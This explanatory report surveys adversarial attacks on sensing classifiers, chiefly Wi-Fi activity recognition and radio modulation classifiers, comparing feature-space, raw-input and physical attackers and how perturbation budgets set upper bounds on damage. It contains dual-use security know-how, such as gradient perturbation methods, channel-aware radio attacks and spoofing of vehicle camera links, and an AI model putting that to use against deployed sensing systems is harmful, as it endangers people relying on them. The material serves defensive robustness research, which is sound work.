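# Attackers who control a classifier's features after sensor extraction, and the upper bound they set on damage

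## How does a sensing classifier turn a physical signal into a decision?

A sensing classifier is a program that reads a physical signal through a sensor and assigns it to one of a fixed set of categories. A car camera uses one to recognise road signs, and a home Wi-Fi system can use one to detect a fall, because a falling body disturbs the radio waves in the room. An attacker can tamper with such a system at several points, from the scene in front of the sensor to the features, which are the numbers the program uses to choose a category. As a shortcut for estimating the worst damage, researchers often assume that the attacker controls the features directly, and treat the resulting errors as an upper bound on what a real attacker could cause. Whether that bound is valid depends on what happens between the signal and the decision.

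*Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2026) describes sensing as a chain. An event, such as a person walking, shapes the signal that arrives at the sensor, and the sensor turns that signal into a measurement. Feature extraction, a fixed processing step, turns the measurement into features. An inference function then turns the features into a guess about the event. The paper describes this chain for radio, but it fits cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) equally well.

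Wi-Fi sensing is a convenient example because researchers have documented every step from signal to decision, and the technology is moving from research into products. The IEEE, which writes the Wi-Fi standards, has made sensing a native function of Wi-Fi in the 802.11bf amendment. Companies already sell home security products that use Wi-Fi to detect intruders, and researchers have built systems to detect when an elderly person falls or a child is left alone in a car.

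### From packet to channel estimate

One example is a recogniser trained on NTU-Fi HAR, a public collection of human activity recognition (HAR) recordings from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. *EfficientFi* (2022), a paper by the collection's makers, describes how they recorded such data. They set up two TP-Link routers in a laboratory, one to transmit and one to receive, and had 20 volunteers run, walk, fall, box, circle their arms and clean the floor. The public collection has only 1,200 recordings, but researchers still use it. *Resource-Efficient Wi-Fi CSI-Based Sensing via Exploiting the Age of Samples* (2026) uses 936 of them for training and the other 264 for testing.

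The first router sends each packet as a radio wave, which reaches the second router by many routes at once. Some of the wave travels straight across the room, and some reflects off the walls or the volunteer. These copies add up on arrival, strengthening one another when they are in step and partly cancelling when they are not. A swinging arm changes the total because it lengthens some routes and shortens others. Wi-Fi divides its channel into many narrow frequency bands, called subcarriers, and the same movement affects each of them a little differently. The NTU-Fi hardware reports 114 subcarriers for each of three antenna pairs.

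A receiver has to measure these effects anyway, as *PINsight* (2026) explains, or it could not reliably decode the data. It does so with pilot symbols, a short sequence near the start of every packet that the standard fixes in advance. The receiver already knows what the transmitter should have sent, so it can compare that with what arrived. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*, write the relation as

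y = Hx + n

Here x is the pilot signal as sent, y is the signal as received, n is noise, and H is the channel, the factor by which the surroundings changed the signal. The receiver has x and y and wants H. Least squares, a method common in commercial Wi-Fi equipment, picks the estimate Ĥ that leaves the smallest squared gap between y and Ĥx. The solution is Ĥ = (x\*x)⁻¹x\*y, where the star marks the complex conjugate. For one symbol on one subcarrier this comes down to division:

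Ĥ = y/x = H + n/x

If the pilot was −1 and −0.6 arrived, the estimate is 0.6. The noise does not go away; it passes into the estimate.

H is a complex number. Its amplitude shows how much the signal weakened on the way, and its phase shows how far the wave shifted within its cycle. The full set of estimates, over all subcarriers and antenna pairs, is called channel state information (CSI). CSI normally stays inside the Wi-Fi chipset, so researchers need modified drivers or firmware to extract it.

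### From channel estimate to features

The phase of raw CSI at a single antenna carries random offsets, so *SenseFi* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that includes the NTU-Fi recordings, follows the most common practice in the field and keeps only the amplitude. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025), which tests how easily an attacker can mislead such classifiers, also starts from amplitudes. It then normalises each subcarrier by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so a value of 1 is one standard deviation above that subcarrier's mean, and differences in power between devices matter less. It also smooths each series over time to remove fast noise.

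The output is a tensor, or block of numbers, that measures 3 antenna pairs by 114 subcarriers by 250 time steps. The resulting 85,500 numbers are the features for one recording of one activity. Yang and colleagues compare the data from one packet to an image, with subcarriers as the pixels and antennas as the colour channels, and a run of packets to a video. Their own version of the recordings has 500 time steps instead of 250.

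Other systems process the signal much more before classification. Some compute Doppler shifts, the changes in frequency that movement causes, or a profile of how fast the body moves in each direction. The Widar gesture data in *SenseFi* consists of these velocity profiles, with 8,800 numbers per sample and no subcarriers. So two Wi-Fi recognisers can receive the same radio signal and have quite different features, depending on their fixed processing.

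Many papers, including *SenseFi*, also use "feature" for the output of an inner layer of a deep neural network. This report uses the word only for the numbers that enter the classifier.

### From features to label

The classifier is a function, and training fits its parameters to labelled recordings. It takes the 85,500 features and returns a score for each of the six activities. The activity with the highest score is the decision. An application may then act on that decision, for instance by calling for help when it is "fall".

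Gopalakrishnan and Hailes trained five classifier designs, from a plain multilayer perceptron to TimeSformer, an attention-based network. On untouched NTU-Fi activity recordings, the five scored between 92.6% and 98.9% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false detections. These scores do not measure how the classifiers perform when someone deliberately chooses their input values.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

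An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, but that still resembles the original by some measure. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates early attacks of this kind to 1988 and cites work from 2004 that showed adversarial examples against spam filters. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to construct such examples with gradients, and most later methods build on theirs.

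The attacker replaces the clean features x with x + δ. The perturbation δ contains one number, positive, negative or zero, for each of the 85,500 features. To find a harmful δ, the attacker calculates how the classifier's error changes as each feature changes, adjusts δ slightly in the direction that raises the error, and repeats. Whenever δ exceeds the permitted size, the attacker brings it back within the limit.

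That permitted size is the budget. Without a budget, an attacker could replace a recording of walking with a genuine recording of boxing, and a classifier that answered "boxing" would be right about the data it received. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers usually address this by choosing a measure of distance and a small limit ε, assuming that changes within the limit leave the true class unchanged. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes measure distance by Euclidean length, ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They chose it because the square of a signal's length corresponds to its energy.

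They set ε through a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, with the perturbation in the role of the noise:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(‖x‖² / ‖δ‖²), and therefore ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖ = 10^(−SNR/20)

The factor of 20 appears because decibels compare energies, and energy grows with the square of length. A lower decibel value means a stronger attack.

| Budget | Largest perturbation, as a share of the features' length | The same, as a share of their energy |
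|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 1% | 0.01% |
| 20 dB | 10% | 1% |
| 10 dB | 32% | 10% |
| 5 dB | 56% | 32% |

If a typical normalised feature lies about one standard deviation from its mean, the whole tensor has a length of about √85,500, or 292, and a 20 dB budget gives an ε of about 29. An attacker can use that budget to move every feature by a tenth of a standard deviation, or to move one feature in every 100 by a full standard deviation and leave the rest unchanged. The budget allows both because the two perturbations have the same length.

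The ratio compares the perturbation with the cleaned and normalised features rather than comparing radio powers, so a 20 dB budget does not necessarily correspond to an interfering transmitter 20 dB weaker than the router.

### Threat models and success rates

The budget is part of a threat model, which specifies the attacks a defence should withstand. Carlini and colleagues build threat models from the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

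An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, which is enough for someone who wants a fall to go unnoticed. A targeted attack has to produce one particular label, as when an intruder wants a gait recognition system to identify them as the householder. Targeted attacks are harder because most wrong labels do not count. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes run untargeted attacks against activity recognition and targeted attacks against the identification of people.

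An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, though some can submit inputs and see the outputs, and others train a substitute model and hope that what fools it also fools the target. NIST's main reason for studying white-box attacks is that they test a system against the worst case. These attacks can also be realistic, since Li and colleagues point out that many Wi-Fi sensing systems build on pre-trained models that anyone can find online.

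The usual score for an attack is its attack success rate, the share of examples on which a particular attack algorithm caused the intended error. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ over whether to count only the examples the classifier got right before the attack. Suppose a classifier gets 97 of 100 clean recordings right and an attack flips 50 of those. The success rate is 52% if only the 97 count, or 50% if all 100 do. The classifier's total error is at least 50%, and 53% if it still gets the other three wrong. Differences in the threat model matter more. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models, because the rates measure different risks when attackers have different aims and access.

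Capability covers what the attacker can alter, and by how much. In a sensing system that depends largely on where the attacker gets in, and a Wi-Fi recogniser has many openings:

- In the room, an attacker can install a metasurface, a panel of electronically switched reflectors, and so change the routes that the waves take.
- On the air, a rogue transmitter can jam the packets or add a signal of its own.
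- In the transmitting router, altered firmware can change the pilot symbols, and the receiver, which still compares the signal with the standard ones, then computes a false channel.
- In the receiver's chipset or driver, malicious code can rewrite the CSI before any cleaning takes place.
- In the cleaning stage, an attacker can exploit the steps that correct phase or transform the signal.
- Between feature extraction and the classifier, malware on the device can overwrite the features themselves.
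- In the model, poisoned training data can plant errors long before the first real recording arrives.
- After the classifier, an attacker with control of the device can simply replace the label.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes state explicitly that their attacker acts between feature extraction and the classifier. Carlini and colleagues observe that researchers studying adversarial examples commonly give the attacker the same direct access to a model's input features, often without saying so. In image research, for instance, the attacker usually edits the pixels with no camera in between.

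## What does control of the features after extraction give an attacker?

An attacker who controls the features can write numbers straight into the classifier's input, without having to get a signal through a room, an antenna or a noise filter. Security researchers call this a feature-space attack. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) illustrates it with a detector that reads a summary of each network connection. The attacker can increase a number in that summary, such as the connection's duration, without generating the longer-lasting traffic that an outside attacker would need.

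### The attack as a game

The threat model has the form of a game. The defender moves first, by training a classifier f and fixing its parameters. The attacker then sees the clean features x of one recording, its true label y and the whole model, and picks a perturbation δ no longer than the budget ε. The classifier reads x + δ and returns a label. In the untargeted version, the attacker wins if

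‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y

In the targeted version, the second condition becomes f(x + δ) = t, where t is the label the attacker wants. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) generalizes the game by replacing the single limit on δ's length with a set of constraints, which could include a rule such as "this feature can only increase."

With a length limit, the attacker can reach any feature vector within a distance ε of x. These vectors form a ball around x. The worst-case error is the share of recordings whose ball contains at least one point that the classifier gets wrong. Carlini and colleagues define a closely related measure, which averages the largest loss (the error score that training tries to reduce) that the attacker can cause on each example.

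A toy classifier shows how much the attacker gains by choosing δ well. It adds up all 85,500 features of a Wi-Fi recording, some with a plus sign and some with a minus, and outputs "walk" if the total is positive and "box" if it is negative. With a 20 dB budget, the attacker can move every feature by a tenth of a standard deviation in the direction that lowers the total, reducing it by 8,550. Random noise of the same length would typically move the total by only about 29, because most of the changes cancel out. Real neural networks are more complicated, but the attacker can still use their gradients to find which way to push each feature.

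### Why "full control" needs a budget

If no budget limits how much the attacker can change the features, the attacker can cause errors in any classifier that uses more than one label. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a recording with feature vector x as "walk". Since it also uses another label, it must label some feature vector z differently. The attacker adds δ = z − x to the features, so the classifier receives z and gives the wrong label.

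The attacker can replace the features of x with ones that the classifier labels differently, or leave them alone if the classifier is already wrong about x. The worst-case error is therefore 100%. This is a valid upper bound on the damage, but it is the same for good and bad classifiers. A classifier can avoid it only by returning the same label every time, which makes it useless.

A better classifier would not help if z is a genuine recording of boxing. A radio attack that reproduces the measurement of a different event also "deceives even an ideal inference function", as Kortz and colleagues put it. With a budget, the game tests whether the classifier keeps its answer when the features have changed only a little, which the defender can improve.

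By a rough estimate, the budgets are too small to replace one recording with an unrelated one. Two unrelated normalised recordings, each with a Euclidean norm of about 292, would be about 413 apart. A 20 dB budget would let the attacker move one recording 7% of the way to the other, and a 5 dB budget 40% of the way. Recordings of similar activities may be closer together, so at 5 dB it is less safe to assume that the altered features still represent the original activity.

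### What "full" means within the budget

An attacker with "full" control can set each of the 85,500 features independently and to any precision, as long as the result stays inside the ball. A transmitter in the room has much less freedom. Its signal has to pass through the smoothing step, which removes sudden jumps. The feature attacker acts after that step, so the jumps they add remain. They can also alter one subcarrier without affecting its neighbours, or enter a value that corresponds to a negative amplitude, which no receiver could measure. The feature attacker sees all 250 time steps before choosing how to change the first, while someone transmitting live would have to make the early changes before the person had finished moving.

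Gradient methods use this freedom. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes mapped the perturbations that turned "walk" into "box" at 20 dB and found them concentrated on particular groups of subcarriers and particular moments. They describe this as "impossible precision" for a real radio attack.

An attacker who controls the features after extraction still cannot tamper with the model's parameters, its training data or the label it returns. Attackers who flip bits in a network's weights or plant a backdoor in the model are outside the scope of research on adversarial examples, according to Carlini and colleagues. Such attackers could get around any defence that works by making the classifier less sensitive to small changes.

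### Why Wi-Fi researchers put the attacker there

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe a system that uses a transmitter and a receiver to sense the movements of a person called Bob. An attacker called Eve wants the system to misclassify those movements without anyone noticing. In their account, she could either transmit interfering radio signals or compromise the edge device, the small computer near the receiver that processes the CSI. They mention malware in the operating system and hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip, as ways to compromise the device.

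The paper models both routes as a change to the features just before the classifier receives them. This describes fairly directly what an Eve inside the edge device could do. For an Eve with a transmitter, it replaces a calculation that the paper treats as intractable.

The receiver makes it difficult to optimise an attack signal with gradient methods. Before a Wi-Fi receiver estimates the channel, automatic gain control amplifies weak signals and turns down strong ones to fit the range the receiver can digitise. The gain usually changes in steps, so a slightly stronger attack signal either leaves it unchanged or makes it jump. Synchronisation, which finds the start of each packet, can jump in a similar way. Gradient methods use information about how a small change in the attack would change the classifier's error, and a function with flat stretches and jumps does not provide it.

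An attacker could instead try many small changes and measure the effect of each, but this is slow. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) counts 120,001 queries to a model for a single gradient estimate on a 200-by-200 colour image. Over the air, each query would require another transmission, and the channel would change whenever someone in the room moved. Eve might still find a damaging signal by trial and error, but she could not tell whether it was the most damaging one.

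If the attacker controls the features directly, the attack algorithm can follow gradients through the classifier alone, and researchers don't have to model where the attacker's antenna stands or how the room reflects its signal. In their white-box tests, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes ran 100 rounds of adjustment on each recording from each of five random starting points. They say this approach gives a "strict mathematical upper bound" on the disruption.

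Gopalakrishnan and Hailes moved the attack because of the gain control argument, but that argument does not establish the bound. The bound also requires containment, which means that every set of features Eve's transmitter could cause lies within the feature attacker's reachable set. They did not test containment with real transmissions, and list a comparison with real wireless attack data as an important next step.

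### Could the attacker simply change the prediction?

The two routes lead to two readings of the threat model. On the literal reading, someone has broken into the system and is rewriting the features. On the stand-in reading, the feature attacker is hypothetical and is used to estimate the most that an outsider with a transmitter or a reflector could achieve.

In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues object to the literal reading. An attacker who can alter a model's input and also read the model already has deep access to the system, so "they might as well just change the prediction directly". They recommend protecting the code and the data stream with ordinary information security, and studying physical attacks instead, such as stickers on stop signs, because attackers usually do have access to objects in the real world. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion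 Detection Systems* similarly argues that a real feature-space attack in network security would require interfering with the conversion of traffic into features, which takes full control of the machine learning component.

This objection is strong when the features, the classifier and the label are all in the memory of one compromised device. Malware that can overwrite 85,500 features can probably overwrite one label. It would then succeed every time without using gradients or staying within a perturbation budget, and a more robust classifier would make no difference. A hardware Trojan may not need to change the features either. The attacks in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) alter values in an inner layer of the network, which a feature attacker as defined here cannot do.

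#### Systems that expose the input but not the output

The objection is weaker when the input and the decision belong to different devices, links or programs. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui et al., 2020) describes such a case in a self-driving car. The attacker taps the Ethernet link between the camera and the driving software. The link has neither encryption nor digital signatures, so the attacker can capture each image, alter it and pass it on. The commands to the brakes and steering travel over a separate link, which the paper assumes is encrypted and therefore out of the attacker's reach. In simulations with Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the attack caused accidents in 299 of 568 runs.

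*STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) demonstrates a cruder version of this attack on a camera link. Its tool briefly halts the camera's transmission, sends prepared packets that show a stop sign or a red light, and restarts the camera. It can also insert only the sign into an otherwise genuine frame.

In both cases the attacker changes pixels rather than processed features, but the two are nearly the same because the pixels undergo little processing before they reach the classifier. Attacks on mobile networks match the feature attacker more closely. Under the O-RAN design, apps from different vendors can run on the same network controller and share a database. In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023), a malicious app makes small changes to the stored data, and a legitimate app's classifier then reads the altered data and misclassifies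 it. The malicious app needs access to the database but not to the legitimate app.

Remote identity checks divide control similarly. NIST's definition of an *injection attack* includes feeding a forged video of a user into the verification process. The attacker supplies the video, but the service still decides whether to accept it.

Wi-Fi sensing can have this division too. Under the 802.11bf standard, according to *Wi-Fi* (2025), the device that starts a sensing session hosts the application, while another device may take the measurements. *An Overview on IEEE 802.11bf* (2023) gives the example of a home access point that detects whether anyone is present and can ask a smart TV to estimate the CSI and send it back. Someone who had hacked the TV could falsify its reports without controlling the access point's decision. Strictly speaking, they would be a raw-input attacker, because the access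 point still turns the CSI into features.

#### When changing the input works better

Even an attacker who can reach the output may prefer to alter the input. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of attack on OpenPilot, a commercial driver assistance system, in a driving simulator. The attacker tried to make the car hit the vehicle in front, either by altering the camera images so that the vehicle seemed further away or by changing the acceleration commands directly. All the tests below included a simulated driver who could step in.

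| What the attacker changed | Collisions with emergency braking off | Collisions with emergency braking on, using the same camera |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| Acceleration commands, chosen to stay within safety limits | 81.9% | 20.3% |
| Acceleration commands, copied from the image attack | not given | 34.5% |

With emergency braking off, falsifying the images gave the attacker almost no advantage over sending false commands. The image attack did far better when emergency braking was on, because the braking system used the same false images and reacted too late or not at all. False commands left the images intact, so the brakes could still respond to the real vehicle ahead. When Zhou and colleagues gave the braking system its own uncompromised camera, the image attack's success rate fell to 48.7%.

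Acceleration commands come later in the chain than the network's prediction, so this comparison differs slightly from the one in the textbook's objection. For an attack on the prediction, Zhou and colleagues report only that the estimated distance changed more conspicuously than under the image attack. The result still matters for any system with a second safety check, because false input can mislead everything that depends on it, while a false output may contradict what other parts of the system have sensed.

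#### Why the objection misses the stand-in reading

We can defend reading the feature attacker as a stand-in for a physical attacker without any of these exceptions. An attacker with a transmitter in the next flat cannot change the prediction directly, and nobody assumes they can. Kortz and colleagues, for instance, assume an attacker who can place a metasurface in the room but can neither read nor modify the receiver's channel estimates. The feature attacker has extra power so that the damage estimate covers whatever such an attacker might do.

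The upper bound is more useful when the attacker can change the features only by a limited amount, because the outcome then still depends on the classifier. Two classifiers can receive different scores, so a defender can compare them or try to improve one. If the attacker could change the features without limit, or even choose the label directly, the upper bound would be 100% for every classifier.

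So the textbook's preference for physical attacks is compatible with the stand-in reading. Both concern the same attackers, but they differ on method. A physical experiment measures what one attacker achieved with particular equipment in a particular place. The feature attack is meant to cover all such attackers at once, but it also includes changes that no one could make.

### Control of only some sensors

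An attacker may compromise only one of a system's several sensors. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022) studied this case in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, using activity recognition from wearable devices. Volunteers wore sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle, which sent their readings to a server. The server's model used 23 readings at each time step to choose among 12 activities. The attacker had accurate information about the model but had hacked only the ankle device, which supplied nine of the 23 readings.

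Kurniawan and colleagues describe the attacker's reach with a mask B, a list that contains a 1 for each feature from a hacked sensor and a 0 for every other. The classifier then reads

x + B ∘ δ

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, so the zeros cancel any change to the other sensors. The mask also limits what the attacker sees. They have to work out δ from the ankle readings alone, using a neural network that they trained beforehand to generate perturbations.

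With the same budget, this attacker can reach only a slice of the full ball. The full feature attacker can reach every point in that slice, so the worst-case error this attacker causes can never be higher, though it may not be much lower. In the toy Wi-Fi classifier, suppose the attacker controls one of the three antenna pairs, and so a third of the features. They can concentrate the whole 20 dB budget on that third and still move the total 58% as much as an attacker who controls everything (a factor of √(1/3)).

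The wearable experiment also showed that partial control can be powerful. Kurniawan and colleagues ran targeted attacks between pairs of activities on two people whose data was not used to train the model. In the case most favourable to the attacker, the attacker had trained the generator on real readings from all three devices but saw only the ankle's during the attack. In that case, more than half of the attacks succeeded even for the hardest pair of activities, and every attempt to make raising the arms look like bending the knees succeeded.

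The attacks succeeded less often when the attacker had to estimate the chest and wrist readings used in training, and less often still when the estimates were built from three other people's data instead of five. Even with the poorer estimates, some attacks worked well, such as making raised arms look like walking, but most attempts to make raised arms look like jogging failed. Kurniawan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each attack relied on the sensors the attacker could not see. For walking, the false ankle readings alone were enough to determine the classifier's decision.

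## How do attackers on the raw input and the physical signal differ?

The attacker with the hacked ankle sensor could reach only some of the classifier's inputs. Attackers who act at an earlier stage are limited in a different way, because their changes go through further processing before reaching the classifier. A raw-input attacker edits the digitised readings, which then go through feature extraction. A physical attacker changes the scene, the channel or the signal, and that change has to pass through the sensor before feature extraction.

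If r stands for the clean readings and φ for feature extraction, the clean features are x = φ(r). A raw-input attacker who adds ρ to the readings changes the features by

δ = φ(r + ρ) − φ(r)

The attacker chooses ρ, but the classifier responds only to δ, which can be much larger or smaller. If an attacker rotates the phase of every Wi-Fi channel estimate by 90°, the readings change by 141% of their own length, yet a system that keeps only amplitudes computes the same features as before. Smoothing is less drastic. A moving average over five time steps turns a single spike of 3 into a bump of 0.6 that lasts five steps. Extraction can also help the attacker. On a subcarrier that hardly varies, normalisation turns a tiny change in amplitude into a large change in the feature.

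A physical attacker has another function to get through. If s is the genuine signal, a is what the attacker adds and n is noise, the readings are m(s, a, n), where m covers everything from the air to the digitised value. The features then change by

δ = φ(m(s, a, n)) − φ(m(s, 0, n))

The attacker does not control n and rarely knows m exactly, so the same transmission can fool the classifier on one attempt and fail on the next. A feature attacker who repeats the same numbers, however, gets the same result each time.

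| | Feature attacker | Raw-input attacker | Physical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can change | Any feature directly | Stored readings or the file | Objects, waves or interference that reach the sensor |
| What happens to the change before the classifier | Nothing | Feature extraction | Channel, sensor, digitisation and feature extraction |
| Knowledge needed for the strongest attack | The classifier | The classifier and the extraction step | Both of these, plus the channel, the sensor and the timing |
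| Main limits | The budget ε | Valid formats, and whatever extraction removes | Power, distance, position and noise |

An attacker can have direct access to a classifier's features while knowing very little about the classifier. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked a classifier that recognises individual LoRa devices (low-power radios for sensors and meters) by the small manufacturing flaws that show up in each one's signal. They recorded signals from ten commercial transmitters. In the hardest test for the attacker, they built a single perturbation using different devices and a substitute classifier, and it still made the target misidentify 81.7% of packets. However, they added it to the data after synchronisation, normalisation and the rest of the pre-processing, to represent the worst case.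 The 81.7% therefore measures what an ill-informed feature attacker can do, and a transmitted perturbation might do less.

### Input space and problem space

Papers name these attackers inconsistently, partly because the fields start from different objects. In malware research, the real object is a program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* calls the set of such objects the "problem space", while some malware researchers call it the "input space". A detector might turn each program into a list of ones and zeros that records which system functions the program uses. A feature attacker can switch a 1 to a 0 in that list. A problem-space attacker has to rewrite the program so that it no longer uses the function but still does its job, a requirement the same paper states formally.

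In computer vision, "input space" usually means the grid of pixels that the network reads. Someone who alters the real object, such as a road sign, is a physical attacker. Many image classifiers have no separate feature extraction, so someone who edits the pixels is both a raw-input attacker and a feature attacker.

Raw input and features also overlap in some radio classifiers. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, feed a network almost untouched radio samples and describe a limit on changes to those samples as a distance "in the feature space". In Wi-Fi sensing, several processing steps separate the equivalent samples from the features. When comparing two papers, checking what processing lies between the attacker's change and the classifier is safer than relying on the name of the space.

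The phrase "over the air" also needs checking, because papers use it in different senses. Flowers and colleagues use it for a software simulation of a radio link. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes use it for a baseline that they apply to stored recordings, where the perturbation has to keep the correlations across frequency, antennas and time that a physical signal would have. In this report, it means that someone sent a real signal through a real channel.

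### Three positions for a radio attacker

Flowers and colleagues studied an eavesdropper who picks up a radio signal and uses a neural network to identify its modulation, the scheme that encodes bits in the wave. The attacker sends the signal and wants to hide its modulation from the eavesdropper while still getting a message to a friendly receiver.

Flowers and colleagues distinguish three positions for the attack. With *direct access*, the attacker adds the perturbation inside the eavesdropper's own processing chain. In *self-protect*, the transmitter adds it to the outgoing signal, so the two travel together and stay aligned. In *cover*, a second device sends the perturbation, which meets the signal only at the eavesdropper's antenna. Direct access matches the feature attacker here, since the only remaining step is to normalise the signal's power. Cover is closest to the position of Eve,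 the Wi-Fi attacker with her own transmitter. Flowers and colleagues did not test cover, but they expect it to be the hardest, because an unsynchronised perturbation has to work at any time shift.

#### Direct access

The main test used 11 modulation types and a network that reads 128 complex samples, or 256 numbers. Flowers and colleagues built each perturbation with the fast gradient sign method, which calculates the gradient once and moves each number by the same amount in whichever direction raises the classifier's error.

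With direct access, a perturbation with a tenth of the signal's energy (a ratio of 10 dB) pushed accuracy below random guessing. Random noise needed 8 dB more power, about six times as much, to lower accuracy by the same amount. Even at 30 dB, with a thousandth of the signal's energy, the perturbation did more damage than noise of equal power.

A second test, with five modulation types, compared networks that read 128, 256 and 512 samples. Without an attack, the 512-sample network was the most accurate. Once the perturbation was less than 15 dB below the signal, the order reversed and that network became the least accurate. Flowers and colleagues had expected this, since a longer input contains more of the attacker's energy.

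#### What the receiver does to the perturbation

Flowers and colleagues simulated the radio link for the self-protect position and measured three effects on a signal on its way to the classifier.

A perturbation that barely pushes an example into the wrong class leaves it close to the boundary, where random noise can push it back. In one example that used BPSK, a simple modulation with two phases, noise with half the power of the perturbation made the classifier right on average. In a larger test, with the perturbation 8 dB below a BPSK signal, an eavesdropper with very clear reception got almost every example wrong, while one whose signal was only 10 dB above the noise got 20% right. Noise weakened the attack for three of the four modulations tested, but in some individual examples it never restored the right answer.

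The attacker calculates the perturbation for a particular window of 128 samples, but the eavesdropper has to guess where the transmission starts. If the window begins four samples late, the classifier applies each weight to a value that the attacker meant for a different weight. At a ratio of 12 dB, this four-sample shift raised the classifier's accuracy by 20%. The shift hardly affected the classification of clean signals, because the network had learned to recognise them from any starting point.

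The eavesdropper's estimate of the signal's centre frequency is always slightly off, and the error rotates each successive sample a little further. An error of 0.1% of the sampling rate adds 0.36° per sample, or 46° by the end of the window. The network had been trained on errors ten times as large and handled them on clean signals, but the perturbation was less robust. Even an error of 0.1% raised accuracy on the attacked signals by about 10%.

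Flowers and colleagues also argue that filters and converters should weaken the attack, though they did not measure either effect. A receiver filters out frequencies outside its channel, including any part of the perturbation there. The analogue-to-digital converter then rounds each sample to the nearest available level. Suppose an 8-bit converter covers the range from −1 to 1, with levels about 0.008 apart. At 10 dB, the attack in the main test moves each number by 0.079, or about ten levels, so rounding makes little difference. At 40 dB, it moves each number by 0.0025. About two-thirds of the numbers would then round to the same level as before and the rest would jump by a whole level, so the classifier would receive only a rough version of the perturbation.

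The transmitter's perturbation also disturbs the friendly receiver, a problem that a feature attacker avoids. For BPSK at 8 dB, the transmitter had to raise its power by about 2 dB, or 60%, to keep the same bit error rate. The effect is worse for denser modulations. With 16-QAM, which packs four bits into each symbol, a perturbation 4 dB below the signal corrupted about 16% of the bits even without noise.

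These losses apply to an unprepared attacker. The perturbations were computed in a single gradient step, without accounting for noise or for timing and frequency errors. An attacker who knows that the window may shift can look for a perturbation that works at many shifts. Physical attackers can also use methods that the simulation left out, such as a directional antenna that concentrates the perturbation on the eavesdropper.

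### Fading, and attackers who allow for it

The simulated link of Flowers and colleagues contained noise and a frequency error but no fading, the change in a radio wave's strength and phase as it travels by several routes at once. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, added it, again in simulation. Their attacker has a separate transmitter, and the receiver gets

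y = H_t x + H_a a + n

where x is the genuine signal, a is the attacker's, and H_t and H_a are the channels from each of them to the receiver. The classifier reads y directly, so the perturbation it receives is H_a a. Each sample of the attacker's signal arrives multiplied by its own complex number, h. The size of h shrinks or enlarges the sample, and its angle rotates it.

Rotation can harm the attack more than shrinking does. If the attacker needs to change a sample by +1, and h has magnitude 0.5 and a rotation of 180°, the receiver gets a change of −0.5, which pushes the classifier towards the right answer.

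Kim and colleagues found that, at low power, an attack designed without regard to the channel barely reduced accuracy. They then gave the attacker exact knowledge of H_a and compared ways of using it. One was to divide each planned sample by its h, which cancels the channel's effect so that the perturbation arrives in the intended shape. Another was to multiply each sample by the complex conjugate of h, which also cancels the phase rotation but puts most of the power where the channel is strong.

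A two-sample example shows why the choice matters. Suppose the attacker wants to push both samples equally in the positive direction and can transmit a total energy of 1. The channel passes the first sample at full strength and the second at one-tenth strength.

| Method | Sent | Received | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by h | 0.10 and 0.995 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Multiply by the conjugate of h | 0.995 and 0.10 | 0.995 and 0.01 | 1.005 |

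Division puts nearly all the energy into the sample that the channel blocks. The conjugate method does not preserve the intended shape, but it produces five times the push. It also did better than division in Kim and colleagues' simulations. An attacker with no channel in the way could send 0.71 in each sample and get a push of 1.41, so even a perfectly informed transmitter loses some push here. The loss depends on the channel because this comparison limits the energy that the attacker sends, whereas a feature attacker's budget limits the perturbation that arrives.

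Knowing the channel helped attackers more than knowing the signal. An attacker who knew the channel but had only 40 earlier recordings did better than attackers who knew only the channel's statistical distribution. At high power, this attacker also beat one who knew both the channel and the exact signal but used division.

In a longer paper, *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), Kim and colleagues added more receivers. A perturbation designed for the channel to one receiver did not fool a classifier at another. To fool several classifiers with one transmission, the attacker had to account for all of their channels together. A feature attacker writes to the classifier's input, so the location of the antenna doesn't matter.

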